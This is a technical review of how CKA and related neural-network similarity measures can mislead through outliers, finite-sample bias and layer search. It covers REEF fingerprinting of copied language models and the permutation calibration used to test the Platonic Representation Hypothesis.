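The block isn't necessary for good performance either. Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty to training whenever one component explained more than 20% of a layer's variance. This eliminated the block, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. It went from 94.4% to 94.5% for a network with 164 convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, and from 74.0% to 75.2% for a network with 224 on CIFAR-100. The penalty also made representations from different seeds more similar, so some of the earlier dissimilarity came from the way the networks had been trained.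 Varying the colours of the training images weakened the block too.

The follow-up affects only part of the first interpretation. The probe and deletion experiments did not use CKA, so they still suggest that some layers add little. But the bright square is no longer evidence that these layers represent a typical image in nearly the same way.

Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025) provide independent support in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*. Using CKA, they also found the block in a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. The block became fainter in the later layers when they restricted the comparison to each image's nearest neighbours. It disappeared from those layers when they used their own measure, which also weights neighbours by how close they are.

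### How far one point can move the score

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved how strongly linear CKA reacts when some points move away from the rest. Take a centred representation X and make a copy. In the copy, leave a subset S of the inputs where it is and move all the others a distance c in one direction. As c grows, CKA between the original and the copy approaches

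$$\lim_{c\to\infty}\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert \bar{x}_S\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\lVert x_i\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}},\qquad \mathrm{PR}=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

- ρ is the share of inputs that stay in place. The factor ρ/(1 − ρ) is 1 when half of them stay and close to 0 when very few do.
- The second factor divides the squared length of the average unmoved point, x̄_S, by the average squared length over all points. It is small when the unmoved group is centred near the overall average.
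- PR is the participation ratio, an estimate of how many dimensions the representation really uses. If 25 directions have equal variance and the rest have none, PR is 25.

The direction of the move does not appear in the formula. The proof shows why. Let z be a list with one number per input, 1 for a moved input and 0 for an unmoved one, and centre it. Once c is very large, the copy's table of inner products is almost exactly c²zzᵀ, because the gap between the two groups swamps everything else. The c² cancels when CKA normalises the tables, which leaves

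$$\frac{z^{\top}Kz}{\lVert z\rVert^2\,\lVert K\rVert_F}.$$

This measures how much of the original table K reflects the split between the two groups. If the split accounted for little of the original representation, CKA is close to zero. Substituting the definitions of z and K gives the three factors above.

Now let S be a single point. Moving the other 9,999 of 10,000 points one way is the same as moving this one the other way, because centring removes any shift that all the points share. If the point has average squared length and PR is 25, the limit is

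$$\frac{1}{9999}\times 1\times\sqrt{25}\approx 0.0005.$$

The two representations agree on 9,999 inputs out of 10,000, and CKA rates them as almost completely unrelated.

A single point has to move very far to lower CKA substantially. Suppose it moves in a direction in which the other inputs' activations don't vary, and measure distance in units of the typical length of an activation vector. CKA is still 0.999 at a distance of 10, then falls to 0.70 at 45 and 0.20 at 100. But if a hundred ordinary inputs all move in the same direction, a distance of 10 is enough to bring CKA down to 0.20. The dominant images in the ResNets resemble this second case, since there are many of them and their activations point in similar directions.

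Davari and colleagues tested the effect on artificial and real representations. They sampled 10,000 points from each of two neighbouring cubes in 1,000 dimensions and moved one cube away from the other. Nothing changed inside either cube, but linear CKA fell below 0.2, and the formula gives a limit of 0.11 in this case. RBF CKA also fell, unless the bandwidth was as small as 0.2 times the median distance. However, RBF CKA with that bandwidth did much worse than linear CKA in the 2019 seed test.

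They then took a convolutional network's representations of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images from the last layer before the output. They moved the representations of all images in one class in a direction that left the boundaries between classes intact. A single linear classifier sorted more than 90% of the images correctly both before and after the move, yet CKA dropped to nearly zero. Moving the representation of one image had the same effect, but only when it was moved much farther.

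Such a shift has no effect on a later layer whose weights are orthogonal to the direction of movement, so the network's output need not change.

### Networks with a CKA map made to order

Layers can also have high CKA without having learned similar features. Davari and colleagues compared three versions of a convolutional network: one trained normally on CIFAR-10, one trained to memorise random labels, and one with untrained random weights. The early layers of the normal network had fairly high CKA with those of the other two. But their filters looked very different, and linear probes showed that their features were not equally useful for classifying images. A plausible reason is that early layers apply only a few operations to the pixels, so images that look alike have similar activations within each network, regardless of training.

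The researchers also trained networks to produce a CKA heatmap of their choice. They started from a trained network and minimised the sum of two losses, one penalising changes in the network's outputs and the other penalising differences between its heatmap and the target. During training, they gave more weight to the first loss whenever accuracy fell too far.

The table gives the test accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, before and after this procedure.

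| Network and measure | Original | First and last layers made similar | All layers made similar | All layers made dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, linear CKA | 85.9 | 85.4 | 85.5 | 85.4 |
| Convolutional, RBF CKA, σ = 0.8 × median distance | 85.9 | 85.5 | 85.4 | 84.3 |
| Convolutional, RBF CKA, σ = 0.4 × median distance | 85.9 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 81.7 |
| Vision transformer | 88.7 | 88.3 | 88.5 | 85.2 |

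Making layers look similar lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points. Making them all look dissimilar sometimes lowered it more, by 3.5 points for the transformer and 4.2 for one of the RBF versions. The researchers also produced heatmaps shaped like a Christmas tree, a goblin, a carrot, a bow and arrow, and a sword, from networks with accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%.

They also applied the method to the block structure, training wide ResNet-34 networks to match the heatmap of a narrow one. The narrow network's accuracy was 93.7%. The network five times as wide fell from 93.7% to 93.2%, and the one four times as wide rose from 93.7% to 94.1%.

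Networks with equal accuracy can still make different mistakes, though the loss on outputs makes this less likely. The researchers also tested the convolutional networks on images with noise, blur and other corruptions. Average accuracy on these images was 66.0% for the original network and between 65.5% and 66.0% for the three altered versions. These results support the claim that the heatmap can change a great deal with little change in performance, but they don't show that the networks classify every image the same way.

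Davari and colleagues plotted the last hidden layer of the network whose layers they had made similar, and some images from a single class had moved far away from everything else. Training had produced the kind of shift that the theorem describes, even though the networks were not given a method for changing their heatmaps.

### Whether this happens in ordinary training

These networks are artificial. Researchers don't normally train a model to make its CKA heatmap look like a goblin, and those who compare ordinary networks may never encounter a class of images whose representations have moved far away for no functional reason. Davari and colleagues acknowledge that some of the transformations they studied need not occur in many applications, and they write that they don't intend to cast doubt on linear CKA or on recent work that uses it. They are more concerned about models whose training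 the researcher did not control, such as public pretrained models.

The reply works against the most extreme experiments, but the dominant images weaken it considerably. In their follow-up, Nguyen and colleagues found these images in networks with standard architectures, datasets and training, where no one had tried to manipulate the score. The images affected a result that the group had already published. The theorem explains why such images have so much influence.

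How often these blocks occur is less clear. The 2022 study covers large networks trained on relatively small image datasets, and smaller networks trained on the same data had neither a block nor dominant images. Nguyen and colleagues say that language models, which train on much larger and more varied data, need separate study. Language models also produce very large activations at particular tokens, so there is little reason to assume they don't have the problem.

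A network that responds far more strongly to blue backgrounds than to anything else does differ from one that responds to white ones. CKA scores should arguably reflect that difference, and a researcher may want to know about it. But a reader cannot tell from a score of 0.95 or 0.1 that background colour is the reason, and will usually take the score as describing the whole probe set.

### Checks for outlying inputs

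The most direct check is to rank the inputs by the length of their activation vectors, leave out the top 1% and then the top 10%, and recompute the score each time. In the ResNets, the length of the centred activations would work well because Nguyen and colleagues found that activation norms were highly correlated with projections on the first component. When comparing two networks, the researcher should drop the top inputs of both, since these may differ. Leaving out a random 10% in a separate run shows how much of the change comes from having fewer inputs. Reporting the share of variance that the first component explains also helps.

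Resampling the probe set can reveal the same problem. In one batch of 128 images, Nguyen and colleagues counted 14 dominant images for a wide network and 2 for a deep one. At a rate of 2 in 128, about 13% of random samples of that size would contain none, and the scores from those samples could differ greatly from the rest. Drawing inputs from another source is a stronger test. The ResNets' heatmaps looked much the same on slightly corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on CIFAR-100, but changed substantially on the tissue images from Patch Camelyon. However, this test does not reliably detect deliberate manipulation. The wide networks that Davari and colleagues had trained to look narrow on CIFAR-10 still looked narrow on Patch Camelyon.

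Davari and colleagues also recommend using several similarity measures, but the choice of the second one matters. Soares and colleagues moved 2% of the points in a representation further and further away, each in a random direction, and compared the result with the original. CKA fell almost to zero, and so did mutual k-nearest neighbours, which many researchers would choose as the second measure. Mutual k-nearest neighbours fell because it used inner products to find neighbours. A point with very large activations has large inner products with many other points, so it counts as their neighbour even though it is far away.

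Outliers had much less effect on measures based on the order of distances. The triplet similarity index of Soares and colleagues is the share of cases in which two representations agree on whether input A is closer to B or to C. Unrelated representations score about 0.5. With 1,000 points, of which 20 had been moved, the index stayed at about 0.94 regardless of how far they were moved, because about 94% of all triplets contain none of the 20. Since an outlier's distance barely affects such a measure, a large gap between its value and CKA's is a good reason to look at the individual inputs.

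## Identifying copied language models from 200 prompts

CKA scores can be misleading even without unusual inputs if there are too few inputs for the number of units. Comparisons of language models are prone to this problem because layers have thousands of units and researchers often use only a few hundred prompts. The problem matters most when a conclusion depends on how high the score is, as in detecting copied models.

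### How REEF compares two models

Companies release many language models under licences that restrict their use. Some developers have trained such a model a little further and presented the result as their own. An owner who suspects this can compare the two models' weights, but long further training, pruning (deleting parts of the network) or reordering the units can make copied weights look unrelated. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares the models' activations.

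The method gives both models the same 200 samples from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. It takes the activations at layer 18 of each model and compares them using linear CKA with the standard estimator of HSIC. A high score counts as evidence that the suspect model descends from the original. The main results table colours scores in three bands: above 0.8, between 0.5 and 0.8, and below 0.5. Later papers treat 0.5 as the threshold for calling two models related.

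Zhang and colleagues first trained a classifier to tell true answers from false ones using the activations of Meta's Llama-2-7b. It was right about 80% of the time on models derived from Llama-2-7b but only about 50% of the time, the same as guessing, on unrelated ones. Unlike CKA, however, a classifier needs the same number of units in the same order, and someone copying a model can change both.

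Models derived from Llama-2-7b had an average CKA score of 0.997, compared with 0.222 for unrelated models. Llemma-7b, made by training a descendant of Llama-2-7b on a large amount of additional text, still scored 0.996, although the cosine similarity between its weights and Llama-2-7b's was 0.01. OpenLLaMA and Amber, which have the Llama architecture but were trained on different data, had low scores.

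The researchers also proved that the score stays the same when the units are reordered or all multiplied by the same factor. They call this rescaling column-wise, but CKA does change when the factors differ between units, as in the two-unit example in the first section. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) tested rescalings of individual units that leave an image network's output exactly the same, and all eight similarity measures that returned a value changed to some degree. Someone copying a language model could try the same method, although the model's normalisation layers restrict which rescalings preserve the output.

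Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of samples from 10 to 1,000. Derived models scored close to 1 at every sample size. Scores for unrelated models were higher with few samples, then fell and levelled off below 0.2. Most scores were stable after 200 to 300 samples. Zhang and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign that unrelated models are more distinct and need more samples, but an upward bias that shrinks as the sample grows would produce the same decline.

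### What two unrelated representations score

This bias is easy to calculate for random numbers. Let X and Y each have n rows and d columns of independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The two are unrelated, so their similarity score should be near zero. The table K = XXᵀ has two kinds of entries.

- A diagonal entry compares an input with itself. It is a sum of d squares, so it averages d, and its square averages d² + 2d.
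- An off-diagonal entry compares two different inputs. It is a sum of d products that are as often negative as positive, so it averages 0, and its square averages d.

The same holds for L. CKA's numerator multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the results. The off-diagonal products average zero because their signs are unrelated. The diagonal products are always positive and average d², so the n of them contribute nd². In the denominator, each table's sum with itself averages n(d² + 2d) + n(n − 1)d, which simplifies to nd(d + n + 1). Dividing gives

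$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{nd^2}{nd(d+n+1)}=\frac{d}{d+n+1}.$$

Centring the columns changes n + 1 to n, which makes almost no difference here. With 200 inputs and 8,192 units, the formula gives 0.976. Tang, Wu and colleagues simulated this case in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) and also got 0.976.

All of this happens because the diagonal entries are around 8,192, while a typical off-diagonal entry is about 90 or −90. Each table is therefore close to a multiple of the identity matrix, and any two such tables match almost perfectly. The match shows only that every input is more similar to itself than to the others.

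| Inputs | 768 units | 4,096 units | 8,192 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

Getting the null baseline for 8,192 units below 0.05 would take about 156,000 inputs.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give a version for representations of different widths, which comes from earlier work on the RV coefficient:

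$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\sqrt{\frac{d_X}{d_X+n+1}\cdot\frac{d_Y}{d_Y+n+1}}.$$

A wider layer scores higher by chance alone. In the brain scans that Murphy and colleagues studied, the primary visual cortex had 997 measurement points on average and a face-selective region had 112. With their 720 images, pure noise with 997 measurement points would score about twice as high against any layer of a network as pure noise with 112.

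### Why the inflation is smaller for real activations

Llama-2-7b has 4,096 units per layer. If its activations behaved like independent random numbers, an unrelated model of the same width would score 0.95, and REEF could not have produced an average of 0.22.

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If direction i has variance λᵢ, a diagonal entry averages the sum of the λᵢ, and the square of an off-diagonal entry averages the sum of the λᵢ². Repeating the calculation for two unrelated representations with the same variances gives

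$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{\mathrm{PR}}{\mathrm{PR}+n+1},$$

where PR is the participation ratio from the previous section, the number of dimensions that a representation effectively uses. The number of units has dropped out. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, derive a more general expression for the bias, which also depends on the participation ratio.

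A layer with 4,096 units may have a participation ratio of only 25, which gives a null baseline of 0.69 with 10 inputs, 0.11 with 200 and 0.02 with 1,000. With a participation ratio of 57, bias alone would produce REEF's average of 0.22 at 200 inputs. Bias would also explain why the scores of unrelated models fell as the number of samples grew. This doesn't prove that the 0.22 was bias, because the calculation assumes normally distributed activations, and real models may share some structure.

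### Debiased CKA

The true HSIC is an average over all possible inputs. With k and l for the inner products in the two networks, it has three parts:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')\,l(x,x')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')\,l(x,x'')]+\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]\;\mathbb{E}[l(x,x')].$$

The first part measures whether the networks agree about pairs of inputs, and the other two do the work of centring. Each letter stands for a separately drawn input. The standard estimator breaks this rule, because its sums include cases in which the same input fills two places. The unbiased estimator of Song and colleagues removes those cases:

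$$\mathrm{HSIC}_u=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^{\top}\tilde K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^{\top}\tilde L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^{\top}\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1\right].$$

K̃ and L̃ are the uncentred tables with zeros on the diagonal, and **1** is a column of ones. Chun and colleagues derive each correction.

- The zeros remove self-comparisons, so tr(K̃L̃) covers only pairs of different inputs.
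- The last term covers chains of three inputs, where the first network compares i with j and the second compares j with l. The zeros prevent neighbours in the chain from being the same input, but i and l can still coincide.
- The middle term multiplies the sums of the two tables, so it should cover two separate pairs. Some of those pairs still share an input.
- Subtracting the remaining overlaps and collecting terms turns the counts of pairs, triples and quadruples into the factors n(n − 3), n − 2 and (n − 1)(n − 2).

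Debiased CKA uses this estimator for all three HSIC values. In the four-input example from the first section, tr(K̃L̃) is 44. The tables sum to −4 and −20, so the middle term is 80/6, or 13.3. The last term subtracts 20, which brings the bracket to 37.3. The same calculation for each network with itself gives 10.7 and 138.7, so debiased CKA is 37.3/√(10.7 × 138.7), or 0.97, as reported earlier.

In that example, debiasing raises the score from 0.80, so it does more than lower scores for small samples. In the simulation by Tang and colleagues, it lowers the score from 0.976 to 0.001. Debiased CKA can also be slightly negative, because an estimate centred on zero sometimes falls below it. A small bias remains because a ratio of unbiased estimates is itself biased, but Chun and colleagues find this effect much smaller than the others they study.

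The correction was available well before REEF, and Nguyen and colleagues' heatmaps from 2020 already relied on it.

### Shuffled data as a control

A researcher can also measure the null baseline directly, using two controls that Murphy and colleagues recommend. The random control replaces one representation with noise of the same size. The shuffled control keeps the real activations but mixes up which row belongs to which input.

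They applied standard and debiased CKA to two image networks, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, and to brain recordings of people looking at the same photographs. The recordings were made with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow, and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which tracks magnetic fields. With standard CKA, the networks appeared to resemble the brain in every condition, including those with random or shuffled data. For fMRI, the score for the correct order was only slightly higher than for the shuffled one, and for MEG the two were equal. Debiased CKA was zero for random and shuffled data, and positive only for fMRI in the correct order. It also recovered a known pattern, in which early visual areas match early network layers and later areas match later layers.

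Shuffling is the better control of the two because it preserves how unevenly the activations vary. Noise that fills all dimensions equally sets a baseline that is too high for most real data. For linear CKA with the standard estimator, the average over all possible shuffles even has an exact formula:

$$\overline{\mathrm{CKA}}_{\text{shuffled}}=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(K)\,\mathrm{tr}(L)}{(n-1)\,\lVert K\rVert_F\,\lVert L\rVert_F},$$

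where K and L are the centred tables. In the four-input example this is (4 × 20)/(3 × 4 × 20), or 0.33. The score of 0.80 should therefore be compared with 0.33 instead of 0. Running the shuffles is still worthwhile, since they also show how much chance scores vary.

Murphy and colleagues suggest that standard CKA responds partly to a general pattern in brain data, because shuffled recordings score differently from random ones. A simpler explanation, based on the formula, is that the average shuffled score depends only on the number of inputs and the two participation ratios, since a table's trace divided by its Frobenius norm is the square root of its participation ratio.

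A shuffled control tests whether two models share any structure. Detecting copies requires more evidence, because two models could share structure even if neither was copied from the other.

### High similarity without common descent

Tang and colleagues tested this on seven pretrained models from the Falcon, Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Qwen series, none derived from another. They again used 200 TruthfulQA samples, but with debiased CKA. The scores for the 21 pairs ranged from 0.61 to 0.80 and averaged 0.69.

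Three of the seven are Qwen models, and the highest score, 0.798, was between two sizes of Qwen2.5. These two presumably share much of their training data, so they are unrelated only in that neither started from the other's weights. But Llama-3.1-8b and Mistral-7b come from different companies and still scored 0.774. The researchers recorded activations at every layer but did not state how they combined the layers into one score per pair. Choosing the best-matching layers would itself raise the scores.

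Tang and colleagues then gave the same seven architectures random weights. Most pairs scored between 0.31 and 0.54, and the average over all pairs was 0.46. Since debiasing has removed the effect of the small sample, this similarity is real. A plausible cause is that prompts with similar wording produce similar activations even in an untrained network. Training raised the average to 0.69. Tang and colleagues attribute the increase to similar training data and objectives. This fits their results, but they did not vary the training data to test it.

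In a second experiment, they followed REEF's settings and compared the last token's activations at layer 18. They used each model's base version and its Instruct version, which developers make by training the base model further to follow instructions. This gave 7 related pairs and 84 unrelated ones.

| Estimator | Unrelated pairs, mean | Related pairs, mean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.718 | 0.843 | 0.125 |
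| Debiased | 0.646 | 0.801 | 0.155 |

Debiasing lowered the average for unrelated pairs by 0.07, so estimator bias accounts for about a tenth of that average. The rest is similarity that does not indicate descent, and a better estimator of CKA would not remove it. Scores for related and unrelated pairs also overlap. The base version of Qwen3-1.7b scored 0.674 with its own Instruct version and 0.685 with the base version of Qwen2.5-7b.

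In a larger test with 56 models, REEF classified every pair as related at the threshold of 0.5, including all 98 related pairs and all 672 unrelated ones. The average score was 0.889 for related pairs and 0.728 for unrelated pairs. A threshold of 0.5 therefore can't separate the two groups for these models, and a higher one would help only to the extent that their scores don't overlap.

REEF does better when it is only used to rank candidates. *Beyond QA Matching* (Zeng, Chen and Wu, 2026) tested it on 22 models with a documented parent, comparing each with the same 19 possible parents. The true parent ranked first in 15 cases and among the top three in 21. A model and its parent scored higher than a pair from different families about 97% of the time. REEF can therefore help an investigator who has a list of candidates, as long as the list contains the real source. A single score for two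 models is much less informative without other scores to compare it to.

### Conflicting results from the same method

REEF's scores for unrelated models vary widely between papers. *FNF* (2026) compared Llama-2-7b-chat with two models that share its architecture but were trained from scratch. *SELF* (2025) compared Llama-2-7b with seven unrelated models on five sets of prompts.

| Source | Unrelated models compared | REEF score |
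|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-2-7b with others | 0.22 on average |
| *FNF* | Llama-2-7b-chat with two others | 0.37 and 0.42 |
| *SELF* | Llama-2-7b with seven others | up to 0.68 |
| Tang and colleagues | 84 pairs of mostly newer models | 0.72 on average |

*Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (2025) found that REEF's heatmaps hardly differed whether REEF compared Llama-3.2-3B with a fine-tuned copy, a smaller model from the same family or an unrelated Qwen model. The paper attributes this to REEF's handling of safetensors, a common file format for model weights. But a file format does not change a model's activations if the software reads it correctly. High similarity between newer models, which Tang and colleagues found, seems at least as likely an explanation.

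The scores for derived models also differ. Zhang and colleagues and Tang and colleagues both compared Llama-2-7b with the same list of descendants.

| Descendant of Llama-2-7b | Zhang and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-1.5-7b (fine-tuned) | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| CodeLlama-7b (further training on code) | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Llemma-7b (further training on mathematics) | 0.996 | 0.998 |
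| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3b, pruned only | 0.937 | 0.674 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3b, pruned and retrained | 0.968 | 0.573 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3b, also fine-tuned on chats | 0.971 | 0.424 |

The results agree closely for models of the original size but not for pruned models. In the second set of results, a true descendant scores 0.42, lower than any of the 84 unrelated pairs. The original table also gives the same three scores (0.9278, 0.9701 and 0.9991) for three pruned models and for three much larger models that developers had merged into another one, which is probably a copying error.

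Some of the gaps may arise because Tang and colleagues drew their own 200 samples and mostly used newer models, which may have more training data in common. Neither difference obviously explains the low scores of the pruned models.

Every paper that reports problems with REEF also proposes a competing method. Tang and colleagues' method, TrFP, compares how strongly each layer changes the activations, and it classified every pair correctly in their test. Zeng and colleagues' method ranked the true parent first in all 22 cases, and the two papers share an author. Their reports of how badly REEF performs therefore call for caution, but anyone can check the bias with a few lines of code. Zhang and colleagues released their code, and running it on both the older and the newer models, with both estimators, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the models and how much from the implementation.

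### When recording too few units lowers the score

The opposite error occurs when researchers record only some of the units. Neuroscientists usually have no choice, since an electrode array reaches a tiny fraction of the cells in a brain region. Chun and colleagues show that debiased CKA is then too low. If each unit's activations have the same variance and the number of inputs is large enough, its expected value is about

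$$\frac{\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{\mathrm{PR}_X-1}{q_X}\right)\left(1+\frac{\mathrm{PR}_Y-1}{q_Y}\right)}},$$

where q is the number of recorded units. If two representations are identical in structure, have a participation ratio of 300 and contribute 200 recorded units each, the score is 0.40 instead of 1.

The cause is similar to the problem with the diagonal, but involves units instead of inputs. A table of inner products computed from few units is noisy. When the two sets of units are separate, their noise is unrelated and averages out of the numerator. The denominator multiplies each table by itself, so the noise is squared and makes the sum too large. Chun and colleagues' estimator leaves out the terms that pair a unit with itself.

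They tested the new estimator on recordings from two monkeys by splitting the electrodes in one brain region into two groups, whose true similarity should be 1. With few electrodes, standard and debiased CKA were both far too low, while the new estimator stayed close to 1. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* explains the same effect through principal directions. With few units, only the strongest directions remain recognisable and the others blend together. In ResNet18, CKA between a full layer and a random sample of its units dropped as the sample shrank.

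This also means that when the true similarity is above zero, the debiased CKA score depends on how many units the researcher recorded. Readers of Murphy and colleagues might conclude otherwise, because debiased CKA gives zero for unrelated random data regardless of the number of units. It does so only because it corrects for the number of inputs.

For language models, this error is usually avoidable because software can record every unit in a layer. REEF does this, so its scores need no correction for missing units, even for pruned models, whose remaining units make up the whole layer. The error still occurs if a researcher keeps a random subset of the units to save memory, or compares a language model with brain recordings. With a participation ratio of 25, keeping 512 units from each of two models lowers the score by about 4%, and keeping 50 lowers it by about a third.

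## The claim that language and vision models converge

The claim that models converge depends on whether similarity scores rise as models get better, whereas detecting a copied model depends on how high one score is. A bias that raised every score equally would not affect this claim. But better models also tend to be wider and deeper, and both raise the similarity scores expected by chance, which can look just like convergence.

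### The hypothesis and its main experiment

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that neural networks trained on different data, for different purposes and on different kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are both shadows of the same world, and a model that learns enough from either should end up representing that world.

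They expect this partly because fewer representations can solve many tasks than can solve a few, so general-purpose models have less room to differ. They also prove it for an idealised world of separate events, where each event corresponds to exactly one image and exactly one text. Certain models that learn which observations occur together then arrive at the same table of inner products from images as from text:

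$$\langle f(a),f(b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}+\text{constant}.$$

The fraction compares how often a and b occur together with how often they would by chance. The proof needs the one-to-one assumption because images occur together exactly as often as the matching texts only if that assumption holds.

In their main experiment, Huh and colleagues compared pairs of language and vision models using 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. The vision models receive the images and the language models receive the captions, so matching rows of the two representations correspond to an image and its caption. The language models come from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The vision models include DINOv2, which learned from images alone, and CLIP, which learned to match images with captions.

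1. Record every layer. For language models, average over the tokens. For vision models, take the class token, which summarises the image.
2. Cap unusually large activations at the 95th percentile, and scale each vector to length one.
3. Compute mutual k-nearest neighbours with k = 10 for all pairs of layers.
4. Report the highest score.

Language models that were better at predicting web text scored higher against the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. The highest score was 0.16, so an input shared on average 1.6 of its ten nearest neighbours between the two models. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with large differences still to explain.

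"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first used CKA, which showed only a "very weak trend", even between two vision models or two language models. It switched to nearest neighbours because CKA also counts how far apart unrelated things are, and it may not matter whether two models agree on the exact distance between an orange and Bill Gates. This is a reasonable argument, but a trend is less convincing when researchers choose the measure after seeing that another one barely shows it. The paper also reports results for several other measures in an appendix.

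The study is easy to rerun because the code is public and the image-caption pairs come from a public dataset. According to *platonic-rep*, a third-party summary by SourcePulse, the repository also includes precomputed features, so others don't have to run the models.

### How width and depth can produce a trend

In a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Gröger and colleagues repeated the experiment and asked how much of the trend would appear between unrelated representations.

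The models in this experiment have between 0.19 and 8 units per input, so the finite-sample bias of CKA described in the previous section applies. The bias tends to be larger for wider models.

The bias remains even when two models have something in common. Gröger and colleagues prove that with a fixed number of inputs, two representations with a true CKA of, for example, 0.25 can have a measured CKA approaching 1 as their layers get wider. They also compared image models that differed only in size, using the same 1,024 images. The score that chance alone could produce rose with the models' combined width, with a correlation of 0.88.

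Depth matters because of the search for the best layer pair. If chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 100 would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on average, and the highest of 1,280 about 3.3. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real increase is smaller. Gröger and colleagues give an upper bound that holds without independence:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{highest score}]\le\mu+C\,\sigma\sqrt{\log M},$$

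where μ is the average chance score, σ limits how far chance scores stray above it, M is the number of layer pairs and C is a constant. The search therefore inflates a measure only slightly if its chance scores vary little.

The chance level of mutual k-nearest neighbours is k/(n − 1), which doesn't depend on the width of the representations. If two representations are unrelated, each of an input's k neighbours in one has probability k/(n − 1) of also being among its k neighbours in the other. With k = 10 and n = 1,024, that is 0.0098. If the 1,024 inputs behaved independently, the standard deviation of the score would be about 0.001, and the best of 1,280 chance scores would be about 0.013, far below a score of 0.16.

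### Permutation calibration

Gröger and colleagues use a shuffled control, like the one in the previous section, to compute a corrected score. The steps for a single pair of layers are as follows.

1. Compute the score with every image matched to its own caption.
2. Shuffle the captions and compute the score again. Do this 200 times.
3. Sort all 201 scores and take the 191st as the threshold τ. At most 5% of the scores lie above it.
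4. Rescale the observed score s:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

Calibration leaves a perfect score at 1 and sets any score at or below the chance threshold to 0. With a threshold of 0.90, an observed CKA of 0.92 becomes 0.02/0.10 = 0.2. The observed score is only a fifth of the way from the threshold to a perfect match, although 0.92 looks close to identity.

The four-input example from the first section shows that a high score can mean little. Its CKA was 0.8, but a third of all the possible ways to shuffle the second network's inputs also give 0.8. Another third give 0.2, and the rest give 0. The threshold is therefore 0.8 and the calibrated score is 0.

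When a study reports the best score over all layer pairs, its chance threshold has to account for that search. Gröger and colleagues apply the same shuffle to all layers of one model, recompute the score for every layer pair and keep the highest. They repeat this 200 times and set the threshold from the 200 highest scores.

Using the same shuffle for every layer preserves the similarity between a model's layers. Separate shuffles would make the layers look independent, and the threshold would usually be too high. Calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the best result doesn't work either, because about 5% of unrelated pairs, or 64 out of 1,280, exceed their own threshold, and the search would pick the highest of those.

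In simulations with unrelated data, the calibrated scores stayed at zero regardless of width and depth. The method also takes little compute for most measures, because shuffling only reorders tables that the computer has already built. With 200 shuffles, linear CKA took 20 milliseconds per layer pair on an older graphics card. The code is public, and PyPI hosts a Python package for it, *Null-calibrated similarity metrics via permutation testing*.

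Calibration makes scores noisier when the threshold is high. At a threshold of 0.90, an error of 0.01 in the raw score changes the calibrated score by 0.1. Calibration could therefore weaken a real trend in CKA for wide models as well as remove a false one.

### Results for 204 pairs of models

Gröger and colleagues compared 12 language models with 17 vision models on the original 1,024 image-caption pairs. For each measure, they correlated the similarity scores with the language models' ranking by performance.

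| Measure | Correlation before calibration | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| RBF CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes distance, as a similarity (48 pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Calibration barely changes the nearest-neighbour trend, the original evidence for the hypothesis, but makes the CKA trend much weaker. Gröger and colleagues conclude that calibrated CKA shows no systematic increase with model size, which is somewhat stronger than a correlation of 0.45 supports. With only twelve language models, that correlation is compatible with either no trend or a moderate one.

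The 0.45 figure also depends on other choices. Gröger and colleagues list linear CKA under its older name, the RV coefficient, but only for the 48 pairs that include a DINOv2 model. For those pairs, the correlation after calibration was 0.31 instead of 0.45. For debiased CKA it was −0.01, although calibration and debiasing are meant to correct the same bias. These results all point in the same direction, but 0.45 is not a precise estimate of the correlation that remains after correcting the bias.

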